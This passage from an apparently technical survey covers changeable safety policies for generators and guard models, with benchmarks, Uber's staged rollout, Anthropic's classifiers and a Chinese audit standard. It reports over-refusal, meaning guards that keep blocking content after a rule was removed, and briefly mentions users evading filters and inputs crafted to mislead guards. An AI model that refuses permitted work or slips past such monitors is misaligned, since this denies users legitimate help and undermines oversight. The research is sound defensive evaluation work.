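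How hard it is to loosen a rule depends on the content. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.974 on allowed requests from the realistic configs, excluding those that PACT's global policy flagged, but only 0.486 on PACT's own test when it was instructed to comply. Models may follow mild permissions without special training, but they probably need it to follow permissions for content they have learned to treat as dangerous.

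A refusal may also come from a filter that runs before or after the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these refusals from the model's own. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Editing the model's rule text would not have prevented the classifier's refusals, which made up about 74% of the over-refusals.

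Finally, the model has to process the rules with every request. If 29 rules take 50 tokens each, they total about 1,500 tokens. At an invented price of $0.50 per million tokens, this adds $0.00075 to each request. In the earlier example, making 12 changes a year by editing text instead of fine-tuning saved $588,000. The added cost would cancel that saving at 784 million requests a year, or about 2.1 million a day. Providers can reduce the cost by storing the processed form of text that many requests share, but they can't do this for PACT's written decision, which is different for each request.

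### A rule text for Captain Brindle

These experiments all used language models, so Brindle's developer would have to adapt the training to pictures. The developer could use CoSAlign's error scores on a large set of characters, each allowed under some texts and prohibited under others. A refusal would always have an error of 1, while a picture of a character would have an error of 3 if the text prohibits that character and 0.1 if the text allows it. Brindle doesn't need to be in the training set if the model learns to apply the text to characters in general, though Zhang and colleagues' weaker results on unseen configs suggest that including him would help.

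The developer makes the first rule change by adding a few sentences. These should give the name, describe the badger, the yellow raincoat and the brass telescope, and state that other badgers and raincoats are still allowed. *COMPASS* gives the studio good reason to demand a separate filter as well, because users will try to get around the written rule.

Written rules are most useful for the licence. The developer supplies a different text with subscribers' requests, which allows Brindle but never with alcohol or weapons. MOSAIC's tokens could not express that combination without new training. A subscriber who asks for Brindle drinking rum in a harbour tavern should get Brindle in the tavern with a non-alcoholic drink, much as the CoSAlign model kept the bar but changed the drinks. The models that Liu and colleagues tested made far more mistakes on requests that involved several rules at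 once, as this one does, than on requests that involved only one, so the developer should test many such requests before launch. The developer also has to loosen the filter for subscribers, or it will keep blocking the pictures that the new text allows.

The developer still needs an adapter to teach the model to draw the telescope as the 200 approved drawings show it, because no text can do that. When the licence ends, the developer deletes the adapter and gives subscribers the same text as everyone else. If it has updated the generator since the first rule change, it should repeat the original tests, because a new version may follow the same text differently.

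## Experiments with separate filters that read a changeable policy

A generating model that follows written rules has to judge a request and answer it at the same time, while a guard model only has to judge. The developer can also edit the guard's policy without changing the generator. But in the experiments here, many guards kept giving the old verdicts after the policy changed.

### Fixed lists and written policies

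Many guard models learn a single list of harms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the developer labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy and the classifier infers the boundary from them. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so it has to be retrained for each new one. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, has a fixed list of 14 hazards. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the developer can exempt one of them but has to retrain the model to change the structure of the list.

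OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a text to judge under it, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and a shop could give it one about fake reviews. OpenAI released versions with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters in October 2025, and anyone can download them. They are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

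OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the results of a test in which each model received several policies at once. A model earned credit for a text only if its verdict was right under every policy. Safety Reasoner managed this for 52.2% of the texts, and the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking for 43.2%. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-safeguard and for gpt-oss, the models that OpenAI started from:

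| Model | Larger version (120 billion parameters) | Smaller version (20 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, before the extra training | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 46.3% | 43.6% |

The extra training clearly helped. The low scores are partly due to the strict marking. OpenAI did not publish the number of policies per text, but if there were five and errors were independent, a model with 86% accuracy on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵). A developer who put several policies in one prompt would still have to expect at least one mistake on about half of texts as hard as these.

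OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, especially for complex risks. It also says the model can be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform carries. OpenAI runs smaller classifiers first to select what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes lets Safety Reasoner finish its check after the user has started receiving the answer. Safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

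The written reasoning helps an auditor, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including statements that don't reflect the policy the model was given.

### Testing the same image under different policies

An ordinary safety test gives each item one correct label, so a guard can score well by recognising risky content and ignoring the policy. A policy-flip test holds the content fixed and changes the rule to see whether the guard's decision changes too. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to train a generating model by pairing one prompt with several configs.

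PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues published in July 2026, has 2,000 cases made from 265 images and 28 policies. Each policy combines one of seven kinds of risk, such as nudity, privacy or the use of brands and characters, with a setting such as journalism or a family service. A guard receives an image with seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and should block the image if any of them prohibits it. Half the cases use policies of the kind that Song and colleagues used to train their own guard, and the other half use 12 policies that they held back from training.

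Their Policy Shift Score is calculated in three steps:

1. Group the cases that share an image and a kind of risk.
2. Within each group, form every pair of cases in which one policy allows the image and the other blocks it. A pair counts as correct only if the guard gets both verdicts right.
3. Take the share of correct pairs in each group, and average the shares over all the groups.

Suppose two policies allow a picture of a revolver and two block it. Matching each allowing policy with each blocking one makes four pairs. A guard that wrongly allows the picture under one blocking policy gets three of the four verdicts right but only two of the four pairs, so it scores 50%. A guard that blocks everything gets half the verdicts right and none of the pairs.

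The results below are averages over the two halves of the benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Policy Shift Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 73.8 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
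| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

F1 can be misleading. On the first half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9% and an accuracy of 50.0%, almost the same scores as a guard that blocks every image. Llama Guard 4 made the opposite error and allowed most images. Each model therefore gave nearly the same verdict whatever the policy required. Larger models did better, but even the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored only 27.4% on policy shifts.

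OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these scores don't show how well the best current models follow a changed policy. People judged 89% of the cases correctly.

On the 12 policies held back from training, Gemini was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard (78.3% against 69.9%), but PolicyShiftGuard got more of the paired verdicts right (70.4% against 55.9%). Gemini took about six seconds per decision, roughly 36 times as long as PolicyShiftGuard. A developer who writes unusual policies might still prefer Gemini for its accuracy if the delay is acceptable.

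### Training on matched pairs

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. In the first, they showed it images with full sets of policies and randomised the policies' order and labels so that it couldn't learn, for example, that the third policy always concerned weapons.

The second stage used matched pairs. Each pair contained the same image and the same kind of risk, with one set of policies that blocked the image and another that allowed it. Let s_block be the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policies, and s_allow its score for "unsafe" under the allowing ones. Part of the training loss was

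max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow)),

where m is the gap that the developer wants between the two scores. With an invented m of 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.7 give a loss of 0.7, because the model barely distinguishes the policies. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a loss of zero. As with CoSAlign's pairs, the model can succeed only by using the policy text.

This comparison mattered more than the extra data. When Song and colleagues repeated the second stage without the comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 fell from 72.9% after the first stage to 59.2%. With the comparison, it rose to 76.9%. The gain came from unfamiliar policies, on which the Policy Shift Score rose from 57.5% to 70.4%, but on familiar policies the score fell from 83.1% to 73.8%. A developer with a small, settled set of policies might do better to stop after the first stage.

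Training the model to reason at length before answering didn't help. That version took longer and reached an average F1 of only 64.6%.

The benchmark uses still images, and its policies are mostly in English and follow a regular format. A real policy may be a long legal document with exceptions in an appendix, and Song and colleagues leave such policies to later work.

### Deleting only the violated rule

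Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, changed the policy more precisely. For each text that broke one or more rules in a written list, they deleted only the rules it broke, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. This imitates a developer loosening a boundary by deleting one clause.

They tested Qwen3-4B with and without written reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, a guard model that its developers built specifically to read policies supplied at run time. In a second test, on a different set of texts, they left every rule in place and changed only the order, which should make no difference:

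| Model | Verdict correctly changed after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate of the three with the rules in their original order, yet it did worst after the deletion and lost 7.4 percentage points when the order changed. A developer who chose a guard by its accuracy on the original rules would have picked the one least likely to respond to a deleted rule. All three models used the policy to some extent, since accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points when Li and colleagues removed the whole list. DynaGuard apparently used the list as a whole without basing its verdict on the relevant rule.

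Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training had weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. Three models are too few to establish this, and PolicyShiftGuard improved a great deal through specialised training. The difference may lie in the training examples. If they rarely include the same text under opposing rules, a guard can do well in training by learning which texts usually break a rule. Qwen3-4B's 64% also calls for some caution, because the model judged these texts poorly even with the full policy, with an F1 of only 26.9%.

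### Reasoning without writing it out

Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more responsive to the rules, but also about 35 times slower. Li and colleagues built their own guard, LPG, to get most of the benefit in less time. It works through three stages:

1. **Intent.** It works out what the user is really asking for, in case the request is disguised as role-play or a hypothetical question.
2. **Policy.** It finds the rules that might apply and assesses each of them.
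3. **Verdict.** It writes a short answer, such as "unsafe, policy 4".

In ordinary written reasoning, a model chooses a word, adds it to the text, and processes that word to choose the next. In its first two stages, LPG instead takes the numbers from its last layer, passes them through a small learned transformation, and feeds the result back in as the next input, without writing any words. Li and colleagues call these inputs latent tokens. LPG uses four for intent and six for policy, in place of paragraphs of text.

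LPG learned from a teacher model that, unlike LPG, wrote out its reasoning. The most important part of the training made LPG's internal activations match the teacher's at the point where each began its verdict. Without it, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points. Another part required the latent tokens to contain enough information for the model to reconstruct a summary of each stage.

LPG took 0.75 seconds per text on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. A version of LPG that wrote out its reasoning was 0.9 points more accurate on DynaBench, a set of difficult cases with about 14 rules each, but took nearly five times as long as standard LPG. The smaller DynaGuard-4B, which doesn't reason, took 0.23 seconds.

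It is less clear that LPG solves the problem Li and colleagues found, because its results aren't reported separately for cases with a deleted rule. On a version of DynaBench modified to include deleted and reordered rules, LPG was right 72.2% of the time overall and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%. LPG's lead was much larger on the other main benchmark (96.9% against 81.7%), but LPG had trained on data from the same source.

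LPG's verdict helps an auditor because it cites a rule by number. However, its latent tokens are unreadable, so the auditor can see which rule the guard applied but not its reasons for applying it. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, which the auditor can at least check against the policy.

### Rules added and removed

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group, tested both loosening and tightening a policy. The researchers assembled 2,000 cases, some with images, in four equal groups. In the first, they replaced the rule that the content broke with a new rule that it also broke. In the second, they added only irrelevant rules to a policy that allowed the content. In the third, they removed the rule that the content broke, and in the fourth, they added a rule against content that had been allowed.

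SingGuard can answer immediately or first go through the policy rule by rule. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Change | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, immediate | SingGuard, rule by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still prohibited, under a new rule | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Still allowed | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Newly allowed | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Newly prohibited | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |

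SingGuard was much better than the general-purpose Qwen model at enforcing a new prohibition, although it still missed 43% of newly prohibited content. It was slightly worse than Qwen at recognising newly allowed content, but Qwen's score there overstates how well it applied the policy, because it tended to answer "safe" whatever the policy, and that happens to be the right answer for such content. SingGuard blocked more than a quarter of the content that its policy no longer prohibited, even when it checked every rule.

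Like Li and colleagues' test, these results show that deleting a rule doesn't reliably stop a guard from enforcing it. They also show that a developer needs separate scores for tightening and loosening. The rule-by-rule version of SingGuard averaged 74.2% over the four groups, but its best and worst group scores differed by nearly 35 points.

Checking every rule took 7.3 seconds per case, against 0.4 for an immediate answer. A third mode gives a quick verdict and checks the rules only if the model's confidence in that verdict is low. This took 0.7 seconds on average and was right 73.8% of the time. The low average time suggests that few cases went on to the slow check, and that most of the extra accuracy came from those cases.

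### Guards trained under one policy

SafeEditBench, by Piao and colleagues, shows how training under a single policy can produce these failures. It contains 62 pairs of images, each with an unsafe picture and an edited copy without the offending detail, for example with a camera in place of a weapon. People labelled the images under five policies, ranging from one that allows all of them to one that prohibits even kissing.

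Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. After training on the most permissive policy, it called every image safe, which scored 100% under that policy and zero under the other four. This case is extreme because every training answer was "safe", so the model could answer correctly without using the policy. After training on the strictest policy, its F1 under that policy rose from 70.3% to 84.4%, while its accuracy under the most permissive one fell from 47.5% to 40.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers instead of training it to copy given ones, caused smaller losses but also smaller gains.

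Guards trained by other developers showed the same pattern. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6% on the benchmark designed for its own policy but 32.8% on SafeEditBench, where the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7%. In one example, QwenGuard marked a revolver in a museum as unsafe even though the policy explicitly allowed historical displays of firearms. It also replied with a safety assessment when asked how many cars were approaching in a photograph of a street.

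Piao and colleagues' training method improved the overall score on SafeEditBench only slightly, to 49.4%. A version of their guard had a Policy Shift Score of just 4.0% on PolicyShiftBench. Song and colleagues report that PolicyShiftGuard-7B reached 61.7% on SafeEditBench without training on it. However, SafeEditBench scores each policy separately, so its scores don't measure how often a guard judges the same image correctly under two opposing policies.

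### Policies in other languages

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese and Canadian French. The researchers extracted rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines in their original languages, then generated requests and answers that obeyed or broke them. The harder requests either hide a violation in official-sounding language or mention something dangerous for a legitimate purpose.

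On these harder requests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 0.84 when it received the relevant rule. All but one of the guards with fixed lists scored 0.34 or less. The exception scored 0.47, but it flagged safe and unsafe requests at almost the same rate. Zhao and colleagues' BabelGuard-7B, which also receives the rule, scored 0.90 after training on other BabelSafe data.

The comparison favours the guards that receive a rule, because a fixed list of common harms may not cover what a particular country's regulation prohibits. A developer faces the same problem when a new law takes effect. The advantage disappeared for harms that most lists already include. On six older multilingual benchmarks, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged 0.71, while PolyGuard-Qwen, which uses a fixed list, averaged 0.77.

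Two other results are less encouraging. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught only 43% of requests that included text designed to mislead it. When the guards judged borderline answers instead of requests, the best F1 was 0.66.

BabelSafe varies the content and keeps the rule fixed, so it isn't a policy-flip test and doesn't measure whether the guard would stop objecting if a regulator repealed the rule. Its results support the narrower conclusion that, in many languages, a guard given the right rule finds violations that a fixed list misses. The evidence that verdicts often fail to change when the policy does comes from the other benchmarks, which cover both text and images but test mostly English policies or don't separate their results by language.

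### Filters that keep a list of removed items

Some rule changes concern a single item, such as a person's address or a particular book. For these, the developer can keep a list of the items people have asked to remove and compare every prompt with it.

CURaTE, described by Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, makes this comparison with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Let p be the embedding of the user's prompt and f₁ to f_n the embeddings of the stored requests. The system refuses if

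the largest cosine similarity between p and any f_i ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the language model as usual. Lowering δ catches more prohibited questions but also blocks more permitted ones.

The difficult part is making the embeddings precise enough. "Where does Liam Hawthorne live?" and "What is Liam Hawthorne's address?" should be close together, while "What does Liam Hawthorne do for a living?" should be far from both. Before deployment, Bae and colleagues train the embedding model on thousands of sets, each containing a question, a paraphrase, and similarly worded questions with different meanings. When they replaced the similarly worded questions with random ones, only 58% of the refusals were correct, compared with 90% for the full method.

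The training doesn't use any of the material to be removed, so the developer does it only once. After that, the developer adds an item by computing and storing an embedding. In a test with ten rounds of requests from three people each, CURaTE took 0.04 seconds per round, while gradient ascent took 196 seconds and O3's adapter and detectors took 328 seconds. Checking the list added about 0.01 seconds to each user's question.

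CURaTE also preserved the model's other knowledge. After three rounds of removals on TOFU's fictitious authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the removed ones fell from 0.51 to 0.04. On the remaining authors, the overlap with the correct answers was 0.96, against 0.97 for the original model. Bae and colleagues paraphrased the test questions because the test would otherwise have been trivial for a method that stores the questions. O3 suppressed answers to science questions much less reliably when the questions were paraphrased.

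ICCU, by Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, keeps a list that people can read. For each removal request:

1. It groups the texts to be removed by meaning.
2. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a rule, such as "The user request is about detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents."
3. The system stores the rule with the group's average embedding, and can then discard the original texts.

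When a user asks a question, ICCU measures how far it is from the nearest groups. If it is far from them, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model reads the rules for those groups and decides whether one applies. This second check is meant to let through harmless questions that resemble prohibited ones.

With Qwen3-14B, ICCU refused 94% to 96% of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and 3.3% of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU. When Pan and Wang asked the same model directly whether each question belonged to a prohibited subject, it refused 47% to 76% of the hazardous questions and 28% of the MMLU questions. Selecting a few specific rules for each question evidently worked much better than giving the model a broad description.

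### Why list entries are easy to change

Adding an entry to either list leaves the others unchanged, so the order of requests doesn't matter and nothing drifts. To revoke a request, the developer deletes its embedding or its rules. The model can then answer those questions at its original quality, because its weights never changed. This makes requests nearly perfectly reversible, which no method that rewrites the weights achieved.

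Deleting an entry may not unblock the content it covered. If two studios have each had a cartoon badger blocked and one later changes its mind, prompts about its badger may still be close enough to the other studio's entry to trigger a refusal. The developer therefore has to test deletions as well as additions.

The knowledge also stays in the model, so the filter, like a suppressing adapter, can meet only an output target. Bae and colleagues call their approach "behavioral unlearning" for this reason. CURaTE missed about 7% of the questions it should have refused, on average over their four benchmarks. Bae and colleagues haven't fully tested how well it resists deliberate attempts to bypass it.

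Like FIT's history of earlier requests, the list records what people wanted forgotten. ICCU reduces this problem by discarding the original texts. But a rule precise enough to protect one person has to identify that person, in plain language if the rule is readable.

Long lists are also untested. Bae and colleagues stopped after ten rounds but expect a real service to receive thousands or millions of requests. As the list grows, an innocent question is more likely to match an entry by mistake, so false alarms may be acceptably rare with 30 people on the list but not with a million.

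### Two filters for Captain Brindle

On the day the studio complains, Brindle's developer could add an entry for his name and another for a badger with a yellow raincoat and a brass telescope. Once the list filter exists, adding these entries takes seconds, and they would stop the most obvious prompts. They wouldn't stop a user who uploads a film still and types "the same, but in Paris", because CURaTE and ICCU compare only text.

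A guard that checks the finished picture has a better chance of catching Brindle, however the user worded the request. gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text, but the developer could use an image guard such as PolicyShiftGuard. The policy should describe Brindle as well as name him, because he may not have appeared in the guard's training data. Copyright and brands were among the harder subjects in Song and colleagues' tests, so the developer shouldn't rely on average scores that include nudity and violence, which many guards handle better.

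When the licence begins, the guard needs one policy for the public and another for subscribers. The developer can write a small policy-flip test before it switches the second one on:

| Picture | Public policy | Subscribers' policy |
|---|---|---|
| Brindle looking through his telescope | Block | Allow |
| Brindle with a bottle of rum | Block | Block |
| Another badger in a yellow raincoat | Allow | Allow |
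| A bottle of rum on a table | Allow | Allow |

Only the first picture's verdict should change. A guard that merely recognises Brindle will block that picture under both policies. This is the more likely failure, given how often guards kept enforcing deleted rules. If the guard did no better than SingGuard did on newly allowed content, it would block about 280 of every 1,000 pictures that subscribers had paid for. The developer can then delete the alcohol clause and check that the second picture becomes acceptable for subscribers, as Li and colleagues did with their rules. Finally, it can reorder the clauses and check that the verdicts stay the same.

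The list filter is less suited to the licence. The developer could remove Brindle's entries from the subscribers' list, and ICCU could store a readable rule against requests for Brindle with alcohol or weapons. But a subscriber who asks only for Brindle in a harbour tavern may get a picture of him holding a tankard. The prompt didn't mention alcohol, so only a check on the picture would catch it.

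When the licence ends, the developer switches subscribers back to the public policy, restores the entries to their list, and repeats the test. It can update both filters that day, but it still has to delete the adapter it trained on the studio's drawings.

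## How live services release, undo and audit a rule change

Editing a filter's written policy takes seconds, but a badly worded edit can block thousands of legitimate requests before anyone notices. A live service therefore needs to check each edit before releasing it, and to be able to undo the edit if the checks miss something. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for its customer-facing agents, which are language models that can also use tools such as a booking system.

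### One rule change at Uber

Uber's guard model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checks each request before the agent receives it and each answer before the user does. It reads each agent's lists of what to allow and block, then outputs a single token, allow or block. Pal and colleagues also tried a fine-tuned classifier, but it became less accurate when an agent's boundary changed, and it needed periodic retraining.

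Suppose Uber gives its ride-booking agent a tool for reporting lost property (an invented example). The lists now have to allow "I left my phone in the car" and still block requests for the driver's home address. The change goes through seven steps:

1. **Draft.** Staff copy the current lists and edit the copy. A language model can suggest wording based on past errors, but it can't approve a draft or alter the live policy.
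2. **Frozen snapshot.** The system copies the edited lists into a snapshot that later edits don't affect. Shadow mode and both stages of release use exactly this snapshot.
3. **Offline tests.** The new policy has to meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult cases, and samples of real traffic. Examples that prompted the edit don't count towards the result.
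4. **Approval.** An independent human reviewer has to agree to the release.
5. **Shadow mode.** The new policy judges a sample of real traffic while the old one still decides what users get.
6. **Limited release.** The new policy starts to block and allow requests for real, on a limited scale.
7. **Full release or rollback.** If all goes well, the snapshot becomes the active policy. If something gets worse, Uber stops the release and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

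In shadow mode, the old and new policies should disagree about lost phones. If the new policy also allows requests for a driver's address, staff can find out before anyone receives an address. Uber doesn't treat agreement between the policies as proof, because both can be wrong. A stronger model labels samples of traffic without access to the guard's verdicts, and people then check the cases where the model and the guard disagree, along with some where they agree.

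Checking how often a guard misses prohibited requests can take a lot of traffic. A guard that wrongly allows 2% of them still has about a 5% chance of catching 149 in a row (0.98¹⁴⁹). A developer therefore needs about 150 prohibited examples with no misses to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 2%. If one request in 1,000 asks for a driver's address, shadow mode would have to cover about 150,000 requests to collect that many. The prepared set of attacks can supply more examples, although real users may word their requests differently.

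Uber can roll back quickly because the lists are configuration, which it can replace without redeploying the guard model. But a rollback may not restore the old behaviour exactly, because verdicts under an old snapshot could differ if the guard model or the central list of attack patterns shared by all the agents has changed since.

Pal and colleagues report that in production the guard wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate requests and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block. On their own benchmark of deliberately varied cases, the best version wrongly blocked 3.6% and wrongly allowed 4.7%. At 50 requests per second on one processor, half the checks finished within about 25 milliseconds and 90% within 61. The system also rejects, without judging them, the 2.1% of prompts that exceed the guard's length limit.

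The benchmark also shows how much the wording matters. One revision of the list of allowed requests and answers raised detection of out-of-scope messages from 83.3% to 93.5%, with almost no change in wrongful blocks. Adding a list of prohibitions to that revised list raised wrongful blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%. These are Uber's own figures. Pal and colleagues don't report how often Uber has changed a policy or had to restore an old one.

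### Learning from users' corrections

Staff at Uber decide what to edit, while *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google, builds new rules from users' reports of wrong decisions. It leaves the base guard unchanged and gives it a memory of written policy items. At each refresh, a language model turns new reports into general statements, such as one that allows people in confidential jobs to share public information.

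Users report few mistakes, and some reports are wrong, so LiSA doesn't trust a new item immediately. Let s be the number of cases that support an item and c the number that contradict it. Then

confidence = the δ-quantile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c).

The distribution represents how accurate the item might be, given its record, and a small δ gives a cautious value from the low end. With no contradictions, the formula becomes δ^(1/(s + 1)). If δ is 0.05, one supporting case gives a confidence of 0.22, ten give 0.76 and thirty give 0.91. An item influences decisions only if its confidence is above a threshold, which the developer can set higher for items that allow content than for items that refuse it.

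General items can be too broad, so LiSA adds narrower rules where similar cases have received opposite verdicts. It shows these rules to the guard regardless of their confidence, along with the evidence for and against. If the memory holds nothing relevant, the base guard decides alone.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on simulated streams of reports, so its results are weaker evidence about live services than Uber's. LiSA outperformed other methods that store past corrections, and still performed well when 20% of the reports were mislabeled.

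The confidence formula treats the correct verdict as fixed, which is a problem when the rule changes. Suppose Captain Brindle's developer used LiSA, and an item against drawing him had 30 supporting cases when the licence began. With δ at 0.05 and a threshold of 0.75, the item would keep influencing decisions until five subscribers had reported wrongful refusals. The developer should delete the item on the day the licence begins and also delete or relabel the old reports, because LiSA rebuilds its memory from all reports at each refresh and might recreate the item.

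### Automatic edits with limits

*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes an Intel system that surrounds a chat model with keyword rules, safety instructions and a check on its answers. After each round of testing, a second language model studies the failures and proposes one edit. The system relies on limits and tests to catch bad edits.

Enmo Safety allows only seven kinds of edit. A new search pattern can have at most 160 characters and a new instruction at most 500, and the system rejects phrases such as "always comply". It then tests the edit on separate prompts. To pass, the edit must not increase unsafe answers or noticeably increase refusals of harmless prompts, and it must reduce at least one of the two. Each applied edit becomes a numbered version, and a log records the reason for it, the failures that prompted it and its test scores. If the system rejects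 an edit, it restores the previous files byte for byte.

In the first series of rounds, the model made eleven distinct proposals. The limits stopped five and the tests stopped four, including two that would have increased harmful answers. The system initially rejected one edit by mistake. A platform error had left 89 scored prompts for the new version and 90 for the old, so a single unsafe answer looked like a higher rate. Khan and colleagues corrected the comparison and accepted the edit, and the log contains both decisions.

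The two accepted edits told the model to refuse less in certain situations. Harmful requests succeeded 2.7% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the edited system and 0.0% without it. On GPT-5.3-Codex, which the edits were not designed for, the rates were 10.7% and 1.3%. The samples were too small for either difference to be statistically significant. In a later test on six models, a revised version significantly reduced unsafe answers on the two weakest models but not on the other four. A developer that applies the same edit to several models should therefore test it on each.

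Limits on permissive wording work well while a boundary only tightens, but loosening a rule requires permissive wording. Khan and colleagues had to relax one limit because it rejected a conditional instruction not to refuse. They also found that one accepted edit referred to "benchmark tool-use tasks", which would make little sense in a real product, and they recommend human review before release. Exact rollback restores the developer's files but not an outside provider's model, which may have changed in the meantime.

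### Anthropic's classifiers in service

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes the rules in ordinary language, generates examples from them and trains the classifiers on the examples. A change to the rules therefore has no effect until Anthropic retrains the classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. But it also cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

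Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that checks every exchange in a cheaper way. A small probe reads the generating model's activations as it writes, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

During December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the successor in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have been dangerous, so the share of harmless requests it would have blocked could be lower. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%.

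The saving in computation is better established than the fall in over-refusal. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs side by side, the older one refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. In the same comparison, the successor needed only 3.5% of the older design's extra computation. That share of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate.

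These rates are for one narrow subject, so a developer shouldn't expect the same rates from a filter for cartoon characters or legal advice. Like Krishna and colleagues' safety adapters, the probe is tied to one generating model, so a new model probably needs a new probe.

Anthropic has also loosened a filter on a deployed model. Claude Fable 5 returned to general use at the start of July 2026 with a new classifier that could produce false alarms (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The July classifier and the biology blocks may have been separate filters. Fewer blocks alone also don't show that a filter has become more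 accurate, since Anthropic would need to measure how many dangerous requests now get through as well.

A filter can become inadequate without any change in the rule, because a more capable model can give an attacker more useful help each time the filter misses a request. The same error rate then permits more harm. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

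### China's standard as an audit regime

Anthropic decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough, while China has published figures for outside assessors to check. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to generative AI services for the public and mainly targets those that can influence public opinion.

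The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern political and social content, including subversion, terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five cover commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven cover violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

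The main figures for testing a service are:

| Item | Minimum or maximum |
|---|---|
| Bank of questions that test for the 31 risks | At least 2,000 questions, with updates at least once a month |
| Acceptable answers from the unfiltered model | At least 90%, on a random sample of at least 1,000 questions |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% |
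| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords, with updates at least once a week |

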